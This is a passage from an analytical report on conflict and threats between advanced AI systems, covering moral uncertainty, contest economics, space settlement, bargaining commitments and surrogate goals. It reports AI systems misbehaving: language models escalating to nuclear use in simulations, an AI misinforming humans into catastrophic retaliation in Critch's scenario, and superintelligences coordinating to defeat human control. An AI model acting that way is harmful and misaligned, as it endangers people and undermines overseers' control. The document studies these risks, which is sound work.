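Few of these arguments are decisive, so a reasonable person may be unsure what *k* is. Suppose someone is 90% confident that it is 1 and 10% confident that it is 1,000. Threats take up 1% of resources, and misaligned futures are worth zero. The simplest method is to average the value of preventing threats across the two views, taking the value of alignment as 1 on both:

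*0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 10.01 = 1.02.*

Preventing threats comes out slightly ahead of alignment, although the person is 90% confident that it is worth only a fiftieth as much. The minority view contributes 98% of the total. More extreme views could dominate with even less support. A 1% credence in *k* = 100,000 would raise the ratio to about 10 if the other 99% were on *k* = 1, and a threshold view could outweigh all the others at any credence above zero.

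This result depends on how the two views are put on one scale. The average treats a good future as equally valuable on both views, so the minority view differs by making suffering 1,000 times worse. One could equally well treat the worst suffering as equally bad on both views, and happiness as worth a thousandth as much on the minority view. Alignment is then worth 0.001 on the minority view, and preventing threats is worth about 0.01. With the same credences and exchange rates as before, alignment is worth about 0.9 averaged over both views and preventing threats about 0.019, so the ratio falls from 1.02 to 0.02.

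A person with *k* = 1,000 may think that suffering matters more than other people believe, or that happiness matters less. Both descriptions of this minority view lead to the same ranking of every possible future, so we can't tell from the ranking which is right.

Gloor mentions MacAskill's variance voting method as one way to handle this. It rescales the values each view assigns to the available options so that they have the same variance for every view, which prevents a view from dominating just because its numbers are bigger. In this example, if the options are a percentage point of alignment, a percentage point of threat prevention, and doing nothing, the point of threat prevention is worth about 0.13 times as much as the point of alignment. This ratio depends on which options are listed, which is a weakness of the method.

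### A moral parliament

A moral parliament avoids the common scale. The person imagines a parliament in which each moral view has seats in proportion to their confidence in it, and asks what the members would agree to. In this example, 90 members would hold that *k* is 1 and 10 would hold that it is 1,000.

If the members voted on which project to fund, alignment would win every time and the minority would get nothing. If each group controlled a share of the budget, 10% would go to preventing threats. The minority could also bargain, backing the majority's alignment projects in return for a promise to favour the methods least likely to fail in terrible ways. Such a promise could be easy for the majority to keep and very valuable to the minority. A minority of 10% would therefore influence the result without deciding it, and claiming a higher exchange rate would not win it more seats. The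 outcome depends on the rules for voting and bargaining, which the person has to choose.

Gloor favours a mix of projects for people who are undecided between upside-focused and downside-focused views. Most should be valuable on both views, and few should be harmful on one unless they are much more beneficial on the other. His candidates include AI strategy, AI safety work that takes care to avoid the worst failures, and international cooperation. He thinks even people who are certain of their own values should give extra weight to projects that others also value, because everyone achieves more by cooperating.

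### Leaving the question to later generations

Another response to uncertainty is to make sure humanity survives and leave the question to later generations. If they adopt a downside-focused view, they can decide not to settle space, or to settle it very carefully. Some people have argued that, because of this option value, even a 1–20% credence in upside-focused views is enough to make preventing extinction a top priority.

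Gloor thinks this gives option value far too much weight. Option value relies on wise and careful people being in control later, but if they are, they will already have avoided most bad futures. He expects most future suffering to come about when something goes wrong unexpectedly, events pass a point of no return, and compassionate people lose control. Someone who leaves the question to later generations would therefore act on downside-focused ethics only where it is least needed.

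Suppose that thoughtful people keep control in 30% of futures, and that those futures contain 5% of all expected suffering. Better moral judgement later could then prevent at most 5% of the total, because the other 95% would occur in futures where nobody with that judgement could act.

This criticism applies well to threats. If AI systems commit to carrying out threats before people have settled how much an executed threat should weigh against a good future, a wiser answer may come too late to stop them from doing so.

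Gloor still accepts that option value makes preventing extinction considerably more important. Some risk of suffering would remain even after long reflection, and later generations might discover new considerations. But he argues that improving the future, given that humanity survives, is probably at least as important on upside-focused views and holds up better under moral uncertainty. He therefore favours reducing existential risk through AI policy and alignment in particular, since both can affect whether humanity survives and how good its future is.

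## What wars between AI systems would destroy

A war can do great damage even if nobody sets out to create suffering. It can kill people, destroy energy and materials, tie up resources in weapons, and leave control of the future with whoever fights best. People with different moral views disagree about which of these losses is worst, and some don't consider all of them bad.

### How each view values a loss

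Suppose a war destroys a share *d* of the resources that would have gone into a good future. For someone who thinks the future's value is proportional to those resources, the war also destroys a share *d* of that value. For example, losing 30% of the resources means losing 30% of the value.

For someone who is easily satisfied, a war destroys very little value until *d* is close to 1. Under the earlier formula for bounded views, *x*/(*x* + 1), a war that destroys 99% of a civilisation's 10²² star systems lowers the civilisation's score by only about one part in 10²⁰. The loss becomes serious only if the war leaves a handful of star systems or none.

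On a strictly suffering-focused view, destroyed resources are no loss in themselves. If an indifferent AI would have run programs that suffer throughout its territory, destroying half the territory prevents half of that suffering. War still matters on this view because combatants and bystanders suffer, and because it makes cruelty more likely and threats more likely to be carried out. It may also destroy resources that compassionate people would have used to prevent suffering elsewhere.

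Easily satisfied people are the least troubled by a war's destruction, but they have the most to lose from a war in which the winner takes everything. Suppose people with good values hold 40% of all resources and have a 40% chance of winning such a war. If the war destroys nothing, they can still expect 40% on average, so someone who values resources in proportion to their amount is indifferent between war and peace. An easily satisfied person would have been almost completely content with a guaranteed 40%, and now faces a 60% chance of getting nothing.

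The odds could also be worse than 40%. Moorhouse and MacAskill see no reason why people with the correct moral views would be more likely to win a war. Such people might be less likely to win if they refuse to use some weapons or dislike spending on arms. A winner-takes-all war would also end any trade between the two sides, and that trade might have made a 40% share worth much more than 40% of the whole.

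| Loss | Value in proportion to resources | Easily satisfied | Only suffering counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| People killed | Small beside the long-term future, unless nobody with good values survives | Small if enough people survive to build a good society | Bad to the extent that people suffer |
| A share *d* of resources destroyed or spent on arms | A loss of *d* | Almost no loss until *d* is near 1 | No loss in itself |
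| Control passes to the winner | No average loss if the odds match the shares held before | A large loss, because a safe share becomes a gamble | Depends on how the winner treats minds that can suffer |

### How much rivals spend on fighting

Economists often estimate the cost of a struggle with a model that Gordon Tullock published in 1980. Two rivals want a prize worth *V*. If one spends *x* and the other spends *y*, the first wins with probability *x*/(*x* + *y*), and its expected gain is

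*Vx*/(*x* + *y*) − *x*.

If a rival spends one more unit, its expected winnings rise by *Vy*/(*x* + *y*)², so it keeps spending until this equals 1. The rivals are alike, so *x* = *y* and the condition becomes *V*/(4*x*) = 1. Each therefore spends *V*/4, and together they consume half the prize. With *n* equal rivals, each spends *V*(*n* − 1)/*n*², and the share consumed is (*n* − 1)/*n*. Three rivals consume two-thirds of the prize, and ten consume 90%.

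The model assumes that the rivals are equally strong, value the prize equally and care only about the average result. They choose their spending once, at the same time, and never get any of it back. Fighting doesn't damage the prize, and each rival has enough resources to spend what the formula requires.

It also assumes that doubling one side's spending doubles its odds of winning. *From Monopoly to Competition* (2021) generalizes the result by raising each side's spending to a power *τ* before comparing them. When *τ* is high, a small advantage in spending is nearly decisive. The share of the prize consumed is *τ*(*n* − 1)/*n*, up to the whole prize.

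| Equal rivals | *τ* = 0.5 | *τ* = 1 | *τ* = 1.5 | *τ* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
| 3 | 33% | 67% | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 45% | 90% | 100% | 100% |

Nobody knows what *τ* would be for AI systems. It could be high if, for example, the side with slightly better software could disable the other's weapons.

A war may also consist of many battles, with each side deciding how much to spend as it goes. *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* (2026) proves that, under its assumptions, such a contest never consumes the whole prize if one side could win in a finite number of battles. But the upper bound on the share consumed approaches 100% as that number grows.

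Rivals can waste resources just by showing how strong they are. In *How Wasteful is Signaling?*, Frankel and Kartik (2026) study competitions in which candidates use resources to prove their quality. In one simple case with a single winner, the share wasted is again (*n* − 1)/*n*. Waste rises with the number of competitors and falls with the number of prizes. In their basic model, making the demonstrations harder changes what candidates do to prove themselves but not the share wasted.

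*Guns, Lawyers, and Markets* (Skaperdas and Vaidya, 2025) concludes that conflict costs human economies considerably more than the deadweight losses economists traditionally study, such as those from taxes and monopolies.

### What a negotiated split would save

If the two rivals in Tullock's model divided the prize equally and spent nothing, each would get *V*/2. If they fight, each wins *V*/2 on average but spends *V*/4, which leaves *V*/4. An equal split would therefore double what each can expect, and both would prefer any division that gives each more than *V*/4 to fighting.

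Garfinkel and Skaperdas's *Economics of Conflict* discusses three reasons to prefer a settlement. A settlement avoids destruction and the other costs of open fighting, spares risk-averse parties a gamble, and preserves gains from combining what the two sides have.

A settlement avoids all the waste of conflict only if it also limits arms. If one rival disarmed completely, the other could take everything with very few weapons. *Economics of Conflict* treats arming as a bargaining tool and a deterrent as well as a means of fighting. Two AI systems competing for a prize worth *V* could each spend *V*/4 on weapons and then agree to split the prize equally without fighting, but they would already have used up resources worth half of it.

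How much this waste matters to an upside-focused person depends on whether the rivals would use their resources well. If both would, peace without arms is worth 1 and the contest 0.5. If only one would, peace is worth 0.5 and the contest 0.25 on average. If neither would, both outcomes are worth zero, however much the rivals waste.

### Wars on Earth

The assumption that rivals can use up a quarter of what they are fighting over is the one most likely to fail for an early war. Two AI systems on Earth might fight for control of everything humanity's descendants could ever reach, but they could use only the resources they already had. Even if they used up the whole solar system, that would be one star system out of roughly 10²². The delay in settling space would waste more than that, but still a very small share of the total. The lasting damage from an early war would come from killing people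 or changing who controls the future.

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) describes how a war between AI systems could kill everyone. Two countries use AI to monitor each other's weapons, and each sets its system to annihilate the enemy and its allies if it detects an attack. One system malfunctions and starts a "flash war". In another version, people watch the system's output and have public instructions to retaliate. The system misinforms them, and they retaliate as instructed, which also kills everyone.

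More reliable detectors would make this less likely, but Critch also attributes the danger to the practice of deterring major threats with major threats. He calls this practice a robust agent-agnostic process, one that tends towards the same result whoever carries out each step. Slower wars leave more time for peacemaking, but they could still end in extinction if, for instance, both sides reluctantly kept building more lethal robots.

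An overview of AI misuse published by the Center on Long-Term Risk gives a similar example, an extinction-level war waged with an aligned AI or a collection of AIs.

Hammond and colleagues also warn that delegating decisions to AI agents could increase the speed and scale of conflict. They cite a 2024 experiment by Rivera and others in which language models ran eight simulated countries. All five models escalated in some form, even though peaceful options were available. The experiment shows how older models behaved in a game and gives little indication of how many people a real war would kill. Hammond and colleagues add that robust AI advisers could reduce escalation by considering more information and more possible outcomes than human leaders can.

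Whether a war would kill everyone or only waste resources matters enormously to an upside-focused person. The earlier comparison assumed a 50% chance that alignment succeeds and a 10% chance of war. Under those assumptions, raising the chance of alignment by one percentage point is worth 1.8 times as much as lowering the chance of war by one point if the war would destroy everything, and about 2,000 times as much if it would destroy only a thousandth of the future's value.

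The future saved by preventing an extinction-level war may also be worse than average. Following Trammell's *Which World Gets Saved*, MacAskill argues that a world that needs saving is more likely to be uncoordinated, badly directed or vulnerable to later disasters. If the average surviving future is worth 0.1 and one that narrowly avoids war is worth 0.05, preventing the war does half as much good as it would if it saved an average future. A similar discount would presumably apply to a world that narrowly avoids an AI takeover, so this argument doesn't clearly favour preventing one over the other.

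### The race to settle space

Rivals could waste far more than one star system by racing to claim new ones. *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998) models colonists who settle a star system, build up resources and then launch "seeds" towards others. Nobody enforces property rights in empty systems, so whoever lands first keeps them. The colonists act independently and vary in what they want. Eventually, the front of the wave of colonization consists of colonists who do whatever keeps them there.

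Competition at the colonization front uses up all the growth. Suppose each settled star system there could produce two more. If some colonists traded a little of that growth for more speed, their descendants would pull ahead. This continues until no growth is left to trade. At that point, on average, only one of the seeds each star system launches survives to settle another.

Colonists who fall behind have inherited the same priorities, so they try to catch up instead of staying to build lasting civilisations. Hanson compares the process to a wildfire that consumes the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks. Large projects, such as collecting most of a star's light, may take too long to be worthwhile, so a great deal of energy goes unused.

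Someone who values resources in proportion to their quantity would regard this as an immense loss, even though nobody has fired a weapon. Someone who cares only about suffering might be glad that so much of the universe was empty, and would worry mainly about what happened to any minds the colonists created.

How much is lost permanently depends on whether a slower group with different values later uses what the first wave left. A group travelling at 79% of the first wave's speed would reach about half the volume, since volume increases with the cube of distance. Hanson considers ignoring such slower waves perhaps the most serious gap in his analysis. He also leaves out coordination among colonies, but in his later essay (Hanson 2008), the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era.

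*Space races* questions whether selection would have time to work. In Hanson's model, settlers make short trips over many generations. Long-range settlement might take only a few generations and use limited resources, and competition could then lead to different strategies.

On a much smaller scale, current AI agents can also exhaust a shared resource. Hammond and colleagues describe tests in which 15 language models shared a fishing lake, a pasture and the right to pollute. Even the most advanced of them avoided collapse in only 54% of cases. These tests date from 2024, and newer models may do better.

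An agreement among AI systems could stop the race without helping people. In another of Critch's stories, three automated organisations are covering the Earth with factories. To avoid conflict, they divide the planet and the space above it into three sectors. Each organisation then expands and fortifies its own sector as fast as it can. They don't go to war, but humans die out as the factories deplete or destroy things like farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

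### Attack and defence between galaxies

Once groups have settled large territories, they can use a large share of the resources at stake for fighting. Whether they would gain anything depends on whether it is easier to attack or defend. Millidge (2025), in *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant*, imagines a war between two equally advanced civilisations 2.5 million light years apart, each using the energy of a whole galaxy. He concludes that the attacker would need to use far more resources than the defender.

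The fastest weapon is a laser. Wiblin, presenting Millidge's analysis, says that lasers from across a galaxy might together deliver 10³⁵ watts to a single target, which could blow the Earth apart in about a thousandth of a second, without warning. But from 2.5 million light-years away, the attackers see their target as it was 2.5 million years ago, and the beam takes another 2.5 million years to arrive. It can therefore hit a star or a planet on a predictable orbit, but not a settlement that keeps changing course at random.

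Projectiles can steer towards a moving target, but at 90% of the speed of light they could give the defender up to 250,000 years of warning, and a small sideways push is enough to make them miss. Invasion ships must also slow down. They have to carry fuel for braking and use still more fuel to accelerate that fuel, as Millidge explains in a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026).

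To use these advantages, defenders would have to give up some efficiency. Wiblin describes them extracting hydrogen from their stars and spreading out among billions of moving habitats, which would use energy less efficiently than structures built around stars. They would also need sensors and weapons. He thinks a civilisation of this size would easily have enough resources for all this, but it would have to devote some of them to defence permanently, even if nobody attacked.

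If Millidge is right, conquest is rarely worthwhile, and war wastes few of the universe's resources in the long run. Wiblin infers that whoever settles a galaxy first will probably keep it. Most of those resources would then be divided up during a settlement period of a few million years. A war on Earth would consume almost none of them, but it could matter enormously by deciding who takes part in that settlement.

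Millidge allows for two exceptions. An attacker might hate the other civilisation enough to accept a loss, or might strike a young one before it has spread out. He expects a full-scale war to last millions or even billions of years and permanently damage both sides' growth. For someone who values resources in proportion to their quantity, such a war could be a catastrophe even if it is unlikely.

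Millidge is not a physicist and warns that he could be wrong about specific points. *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, an unsigned physics review, finds that several steps in his argument fail, although the main conclusion may survive. For example, he expects habitats to be sheltered behind a giant black hole, but its gravity would focus light there. The defender's advantage also depends heavily on distance, so it offers little reassurance about AI systems on the same planet or in the same solar system, where signals take hours at most.

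Torres was more pessimistic about life in space and warned of the adverse consequences of colonizing it. *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* responds that this "Hobbesian" picture is largely flawed, but accepts that any strategy for humanity's future in space should take s-risks into account.

### What researchers have estimated

*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, 2021) gives a rough idea of how AI safety and governance researchers once compared war with misalignment. Of the 135 researchers contacted in August 2020, 75 responded. Assuming that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, they estimated the probability of each of several scenarios.

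The median estimate was between 10% and 12.5% for each of the five named scenarios, including war, and 20% for "other scenarios". Three of the named scenarios involved misaligned AI systems taking control or gradually displacing human influence. The median respondent gave these three a combined 50%, so war got about a fifth to a quarter as much probability as misalignment.

These are shares of the total risk from AI. If someone thought AI had a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, a 10% share for war would mean a 1% chance of an existential catastrophe from war.

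The survey defined war as a conflict between humans that AI had made worse, with deliberate human actions as the immediate cause. This definition could include a war fought with AI weapons, but it does not clearly include one started by AI systems. The question did not cover wars that destroyed only part of a good future.

Respondents also disagreed widely, which the medians don't show. Each scenario received a probability of 70% or more from at least one respondent, while 89% of respondents gave at least two scenarios 10% or less. On a scale from 0 for complete uncertainty to 6 for complete certainty, respondents' median confidence was 2.

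One reader calculated from the results that improving cooperation was only about half as important as solving the hard version of alignment. Clarke doubted that anyone could draw this conclusion, because respondents were very uncertain, the scenarios overlapped, and work in one field could reduce several risks. He expected some kinds of cooperation to make both war and catastrophic misalignment less likely, and thought comparing specific projects would be more useful. The reader replied that uncertain estimates could still be worth using if nobody had better ones.

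Clarke pointed to a 2016 survey of AI researchers in general and an updated version from 2022. Both covered the overall probability of very bad outcomes, but not in detail how those outcomes would come about, so they provide no separate estimate for war.

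## How likely capable AI systems are to fight or carry out threats

Nobody has a good estimate of how often capable AI systems would go to war or carry out threats. Most of the debate is about whether they would ever have a reason to do either.

### The case for expecting peace

Because fighting wastes resources, there is nearly always a deal that both sides would prefer to a fight, and capable systems should be good at finding it. For example, two AI systems disputing a region could agree to fight over only 1% of it and let the winner have the rest. They might also make firmer promises than humans can, since rivals can inspect the code that determines what they will do.

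Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expects superintelligent systems to coordinate well. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he argues that sufficiently intelligent agents could coordinate by reasoning about each other's code and could probably behave as a single agent. He considers this bad for humans because it would defeat any plan to control AI systems by setting them against each other.

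Game theory gives some support to the view that capable AI systems could avoid fighting. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players would both do better if both cooperated, but each gains by betraying the other, whatever the other does. Now suppose each player submits a program that can read the other's code. One such program cooperates if the other's code is identical to its own and betrays it otherwise. If both players submit this program, both cooperate, and neither would gain by switching. Clifton cites a more general result that peace is always available as an equilibrium (a set of strategies that no agent would gain by abandoning alone) for agents that have no secrets from each other and can make conditional commitments and randomise together.

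A similar argument applies to threats. In the earlier example, pressing the button cost Alice $500 and she demanded $1,000, so a binding threat was profitable only if Bob gave in more than one time in three. If she knows that Bob never gives in, a binding threat would certainly lose her $500, so she shouldn't make one. If she doesn't, Bob loses nothing by having this policy.

### Hidden strength and shifting power

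Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022) reply in *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* that great capability may not be enough to prevent conflict between AI systems. In the part of the series on the causes of conflict, Clifton builds on political scientist James Fearon's work on why rational states go to war.

One cause of conflict is private information. Suppose A and B dispute something worth 100, and a war would reduce each side's payoff by 10. B is either strong, with a 70% chance of winning, or weak, with a 30% chance, and A doesn't know which. A strong B expects 60 from a war and rejects any smaller offer, while a weak B accepts 20. If A offers 60, it is sure of peace and keeps 40. If A offers 20, it keeps 80 when B is weak, but when B is strong they fight and A expects only 20. The low offer is better for A if it thinks B is more than one-third likely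 to be weak. If A puts that chance at 80%, it expects 68 on average from the low offer, but one time in five the offer leads to a war that is worse for both than some peaceful split.

If B is strong, it would like to prove it. If proof is easy, A will assume B is weak when B offers none. But proof could expose something A might exploit, such as a secret weapon. Clifton suggests that AI systems could make copies of themselves, let the copies inspect each other, and have them report back only what a deal requires. DiGiovanni and Clifton, in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, study a related solution, in which agents reveal information only if the other side commits to a particular agreement.

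AI systems might also fight because they can't make binding promises. Suppose A would win a war today with a probability of 60%, but its chance will soon fall to 30%. If 100 is at stake and each side loses 10 by fighting, war now is worth 50 to A and 30 to B. Once B is stronger, it can expect 60 from a war, so it won't accept any deal that leaves A more than 40. A therefore attacks now. Both would prefer a treaty that permanently gave A 60 and B 40, but B would later gain by breaking it. AI systems might solve this problem by jointly building a successor whose goal is to keep the treaty.

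Clifton doubts that these solutions will always be available. Early AI systems may be able to start a destructive war before they can inspect a rival or design a trustworthy successor. A system that takes time to become more transparent could also fall behind rivals that don't. Much later, a civilisation's willingness to fight may depend on so many details that others could learn it only by running simulations that need a lot of computing power.

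Partial progress could make things worse, because if threats become more credible, some agents may make more of them, and more may end badly. Two systems may also be too uncertain about each other to agree on a safe way to exchange information. Private information and broken promises are therefore most worrying in the early years of advanced AI, and the argument that capable systems will avoid conflict is strongest for mature systems that have had time to study each other.

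### When both sides demand 60%

Better commitment technology doesn't solve the problem of incompatible commitments, and may make it worse. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* gives the example of two AI systems that can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a contested resource. Because each needs time to verify what the other has done, both may lock in the demand before either sees that the other has done the same.

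A hypothetical example shows why a rational system might take this risk. Suppose two systems want a resource worth 100. If both are flexible, they split it equally. If only one locks in a demand for 60, the other accepts 40. If both lock in that demand, they fight, and each ends up with 10.

| | The other stays flexible | The other locks in 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Stay flexible | 50 | 40 |
| Lock in 60% | 60 | 10 |

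An AI that locks in gains 10 if the other AI is flexible and loses 30 if the other also locks in, so locking in is worthwhile when the chance that the other locks in is below 25%. If each AI puts this chance at 20%, both lock in and they fight.

The optimist can answer that capable systems would take fewer risks if war were worse. If a war left each of them at −100, locking in would be worthwhile only if the other had less than a one in 15 chance of doing the same. If each system locks in at random with the probability that makes the other indifferent, they fight one time in 16 in the original example and one time in 225 when war leaves each at −100.

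This answer assumes that each system correctly judges how likely the other is to lock in. Two systems that had never met might have little basis for that judgement, however intelligent they were. In DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, agents may be wrong about each other's commitments, and nothing guarantees that they reach an equilibrium.

DiGiovanni explains why AIs might reject an obvious safeguard, which is for each to demand 60% unless it finds that the other has made an incompatible commitment. A rival that knows an AI will back down when demands clash can exploit this by making a high demand, so each may prefer a commitment with no exceptions. More sophisticated rules could help. For example, Alice's program could demand everything if it can prove that Bob's would eventually give in, and otherwise insist on at least half. This program doesn't simply yield to whoever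 commits first, but Alice needs time and skill to write it, and Bob may commit before she has finished.

### Refusing threats when the other side commits first

A policy of refusing threats works best if the threatener sees it before making a commitment. If Alice has already committed to pressing the button unless Bob pays, Bob can either pay $1,000 or lose $10,000, and paying is better if he considers only this threat. His reason for refusing must be that people who expect him to refuse won't threaten him.

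The strength of this reason depends on how many people would threaten Bob even if he refused to pay. Suppose everyone with such a button would threaten him if he paid, costing him $1,000 each time. If he refuses, most are deterred, but he loses $10,000 for each one who isn't. Refusing is cheaper only if fewer than one in ten would go ahead. If the threatened harm were a thousand times the demand, refusing would be cheaper only if fewer than one in a thousand would go ahead. Refusing is therefore a good policy against threats barely large enough to work, but a risky one against the extreme threats that worry suffering-focused people most.

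Alice might threaten Bob even if he refuses to pay, because she may be unable to tell him from people who pay. If more than a third of her possible targets pay, threatening all of them is profitable, and everyone who refuses suffers, including Bob. She may also commit to her threat before learning Bob's policy, hoping to commit before he does. DiGiovanni's model allows agents to close their information channels, so that a rival gains nothing by committing early. Bob could do this to show Alice that her threat won't influence him. But Alice could also do it to show that his refusal won't influence her, and if both do, she presses the button.

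Repeated encounters should help Bob, since others learn from each refusal that threatening him is unprofitable. DiGiovanni's model leaves out this reputation effect because it includes only two agents. But reputation may offer little protection in a dispute that happens only once, such as the first division of space.

To refuse threats, an AI must also be able to recognise them. In the 60% example, each AI might consider its own demand fair and the other's extortionate. Yudkowsky has proposed a way for agents with different ideas of fairness to bargain without rewarding greed. In a version for take-it-or-leave-it demands, an agent that thinks 50% is fair accepts a demand for 60% with a probability just under five in six. Otherwise, it refuses and both get nothing. The other side averages slightly less than 50%, so it gains nothing by asking for more than half. However, if the other side sincerely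 believes 60% is fair, both still get nothing about one time in six.

Refusing to give in to threats is stable among agents that can read each other's policies, respond to incentives and roughly agree on what counts as a threat. Mature AI systems might meet these conditions, but systems racing to commit first might not.

### Agents that want to fight

The arguments so far assume that both sides dislike conflict. A purely spiteful agent gains whatever its rival loses, so there may be no deal that both would prefer to fighting. An unforgiving agent would rather punish its rival indefinitely than accept less than the settlement it wants. Clifton considers such extreme preferences unlikely, but milder versions make the other causes of conflict more dangerous by leaving fewer deals that both sides would accept.

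Suppose two equally strong agents are disputing something worth 100, and war would cost each of them 10. Without spite, each will accept anything above 40, so the range of acceptable deals is 20 points wide. If each instead gains half a unit from every unit the other loses, each insists on about 47, and the range shrinks to less than seven points. If each values the other's losses as much as its own gains, there is no deal that both prefer to war.

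Spite also weakens the case for refusing threats. If Alice enjoys Bob's loss enough to make up for the $500 it costs her to carry out her threat, his refusal no longer deters her.

Developers could create spite by accident if they select whichever system performs best relative to its opponents, because harming an opponent improves a system's ranking even if it lowers the system's own score.

### Surrogate goals and simulated conflict

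Some researchers would rather make conflict less harmful than try to remove every cause of it. Safe Pareto improvements (SPIs), which are changes in bargaining that benefit every side, let agents keep making the same demands but do less damage if they end up in conflict.

One kind of SPI is a surrogate goal, an extra goal meant to divert threats away from the things an agent really cares about. In the case from the start of the report, System A threatened to mistreat animals unless System B gave up resources. B's designers could make B dislike simulated clouds, Clifton's example of a harmless target, slightly more than it dislikes animal suffering. A would then do at least as well by threatening to simulate clouds. If B refused and A carried out the threat, A would waste some computing power, but no animals would suffer.

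B has to concede about as often to the new threat as it would have to the old one. Conceding less often would lead A to threaten animals again, while conceding much more often would encourage extortion. B might also have to compensate A for the risk that the new goal isn't genuine. For example, if mistreating the animals would take 10 units of A's resources, B could concede equally often to a cloud threat that would take only 8.

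A second kind is simulated conflict, in which agents bargain as they otherwise would but accept the result of a simulated war if they can't agree. DiGiovanni describes a more general method called renegotiation. In his example, two AI systems are deciding what values to give a successor. One insists on half the influence over those values, while the other insists on 80% and will trigger a doomsday device if it doesn't get it. Both could add a clause under which, if their demands clash, they try to seize control without doomsday devices. They would still fight, and neither would have lowered its demand, but both would be better off than if the device had gone off.

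SPIs are therefore most valuable to people who worry mainly about how terrible a conflict could be. A surrogate goal could prevent nearly all the suffering from an executed threat even if it prevented no threats.

### When agents would agree to an SPI

An agent could benefit from a safe Pareto improvement (SPI) and still refuse it if it feared that its rival would bargain harder as a result. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024) prove in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* that agents would choose renegotiation under certain conditions.

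In their example, two people have AI assistants arrange a meeting. The first slot is worth 3 to the first person and 1 to the second, and the second slot reverses those values. The third slot is worth 1 to each. If the assistants don't agree, there is no meeting and both people get zero. Each assistant thinks the other is likely to yield, so each insists on its own person's favourite and the meeting never happens. With a renegotiation clause that sends all such clashes to the third slot, both people get 1.

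The proof assumes that each agent can read the other's program exactly, including how it would have responded to different programs. It also assumes that the agents choose their programs independently, so neither can influence the other by going first, and that they are certain nobody will punish them for being willing to renegotiate. Under these assumptions, adding a renegotiation clause never lowers an agent's expected result, and the agents add one if they prefer more chances to cooperate, all else being equal.

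Agents might still disagree about which SPI to use, which would recreate the original bargaining problem. DiGiovanni and colleagues largely avoid this by having each agent announce a set of outcomes it would accept, rather than just one. If the sets overlap, a rule agreed in advance picks an outcome from the overlap. Under similar assumptions, each agent will include enough outcomes to guarantee that both do at least as well as they would in their least favourite efficient outcome, meaning one where no alternative is better for both. In the 60% example, this would guarantee each AI at least 40, compared with 10 from fighting. Up to 20 of the 100 could still be wasted, because the agents might not reach an efficient deal.

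Some of these assumptions may fail. DiGiovanni reports unpublished work suggesting that the main argument may still hold when agents commit at different times, but he still needs to check this. He also thinks the published procedure needs a repair because it offers a fallback unconditionally, so a rival risks little by renegotiating more aggressively. Making the offer conditional appears to fix this, but he has not yet confirmed it formally.

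Another difficulty is that an AI may demand more if it expects an SPI to limit the damage from conflict, much as insurance can make people careless. Suppose it demands 60% whether or not its rival joins the SPI, but would have demanded only 50% had it known in advance that the rival wouldn't join. The rival loses nothing by joining, but the prospect of an SPI has still raised the demand. DiGiovanni leaves open whether rivals would insist on ruling out such increases.

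The order in which an AI adopts a surrogate goal and settles its demands may therefore matter. If it adopts the surrogate goal first, it will dislike the threats that its later demands provoke, so it has a reason to keep those demands moderate. It has less reason to moderate them if it settles them first, knowing that threats will soon target the surrogate goal instead of its current goals.

### If capable systems would use SPIs anyway

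CLR accepts that advanced AI systems will probably use safe Pareto improvements (SPIs) by default. DiGiovanni writes that this is "arguably not overwhelmingly likely", because the systems or the people directing them could rule SPIs out by mistake. For instance, developers might strictly forbid an AI from changing its values without human approval. If a war between AI systems killed everyone, nobody would be left to approve a surrogate goal. Developers could avoid this by making an exception for surrogate goals when nobody can be consulted. SPIs might also come too late for conflicts that break out early.

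This concession limits how much research on SPIs can achieve. Suppose that without SPIs, AI systems would carry out terrible threats in 5% of futures. If they adopt effective SPIs in 80% of futures, and adoption is unrelated to the risk, they would carry out such threats in only 1% of futures. No project could then reduce the risk by more than one percentage point.

But adoption is probably related to the risk, because systems that make hasty, crude commitments are more likely both to clash and to rule out SPIs. Suppose that, if SPIs did nothing to prevent them, terrible threats would occur in 2% of the futures where systems adopt SPIs and 17% of the futures where they don't. The total risk is still 5%, but SPIs now remove only 1.6 percentage points of it and leave 3.4.

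The concession doesn't change the value of removing one percentage point of risk. The last point matters as much as the first to someone who expects executed threats to cause a large share of all suffering. The Center on Long-Term Risk still describes work on SPIs as one of the most impactful career paths for people who share its priorities. The concession matters more to someone who ranks conflict and misalignment close together, because a smaller remaining risk of conflict could lead them to prioritize alignment. Optimism about alignment has the opposite effect, because if developers will probably solve it anyway, less misalignment risk remains to be prevented.

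### Simulated nuclear crises

Experiments with language models give some evidence of how current AI systems behave in a conflict. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) had three models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in a simulation called Project Kahn. In each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention, and then chose an action that didn't have to match that intention. They chose at the same time from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Accidents sometimes made an action more extreme than the one the model had chosen.

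The models played 21 games totaling 329 turns. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of games and threatened a strategic nuclear attack in 76%. All-out nuclear attacks were rare. Gemini chose one deliberately, and accidents turned two of GPT-5.2's less extreme choices into all-out attacks. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing.

Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear threats and attacks, and after 18% of those that reached the level of tactical use. If Alice's threats worked only a quarter of the time, she would lose $125 on average. The models kept escalating anyway. Two copies of Claude, which believed each other's threats, reached nuclear use by the fourth turn.

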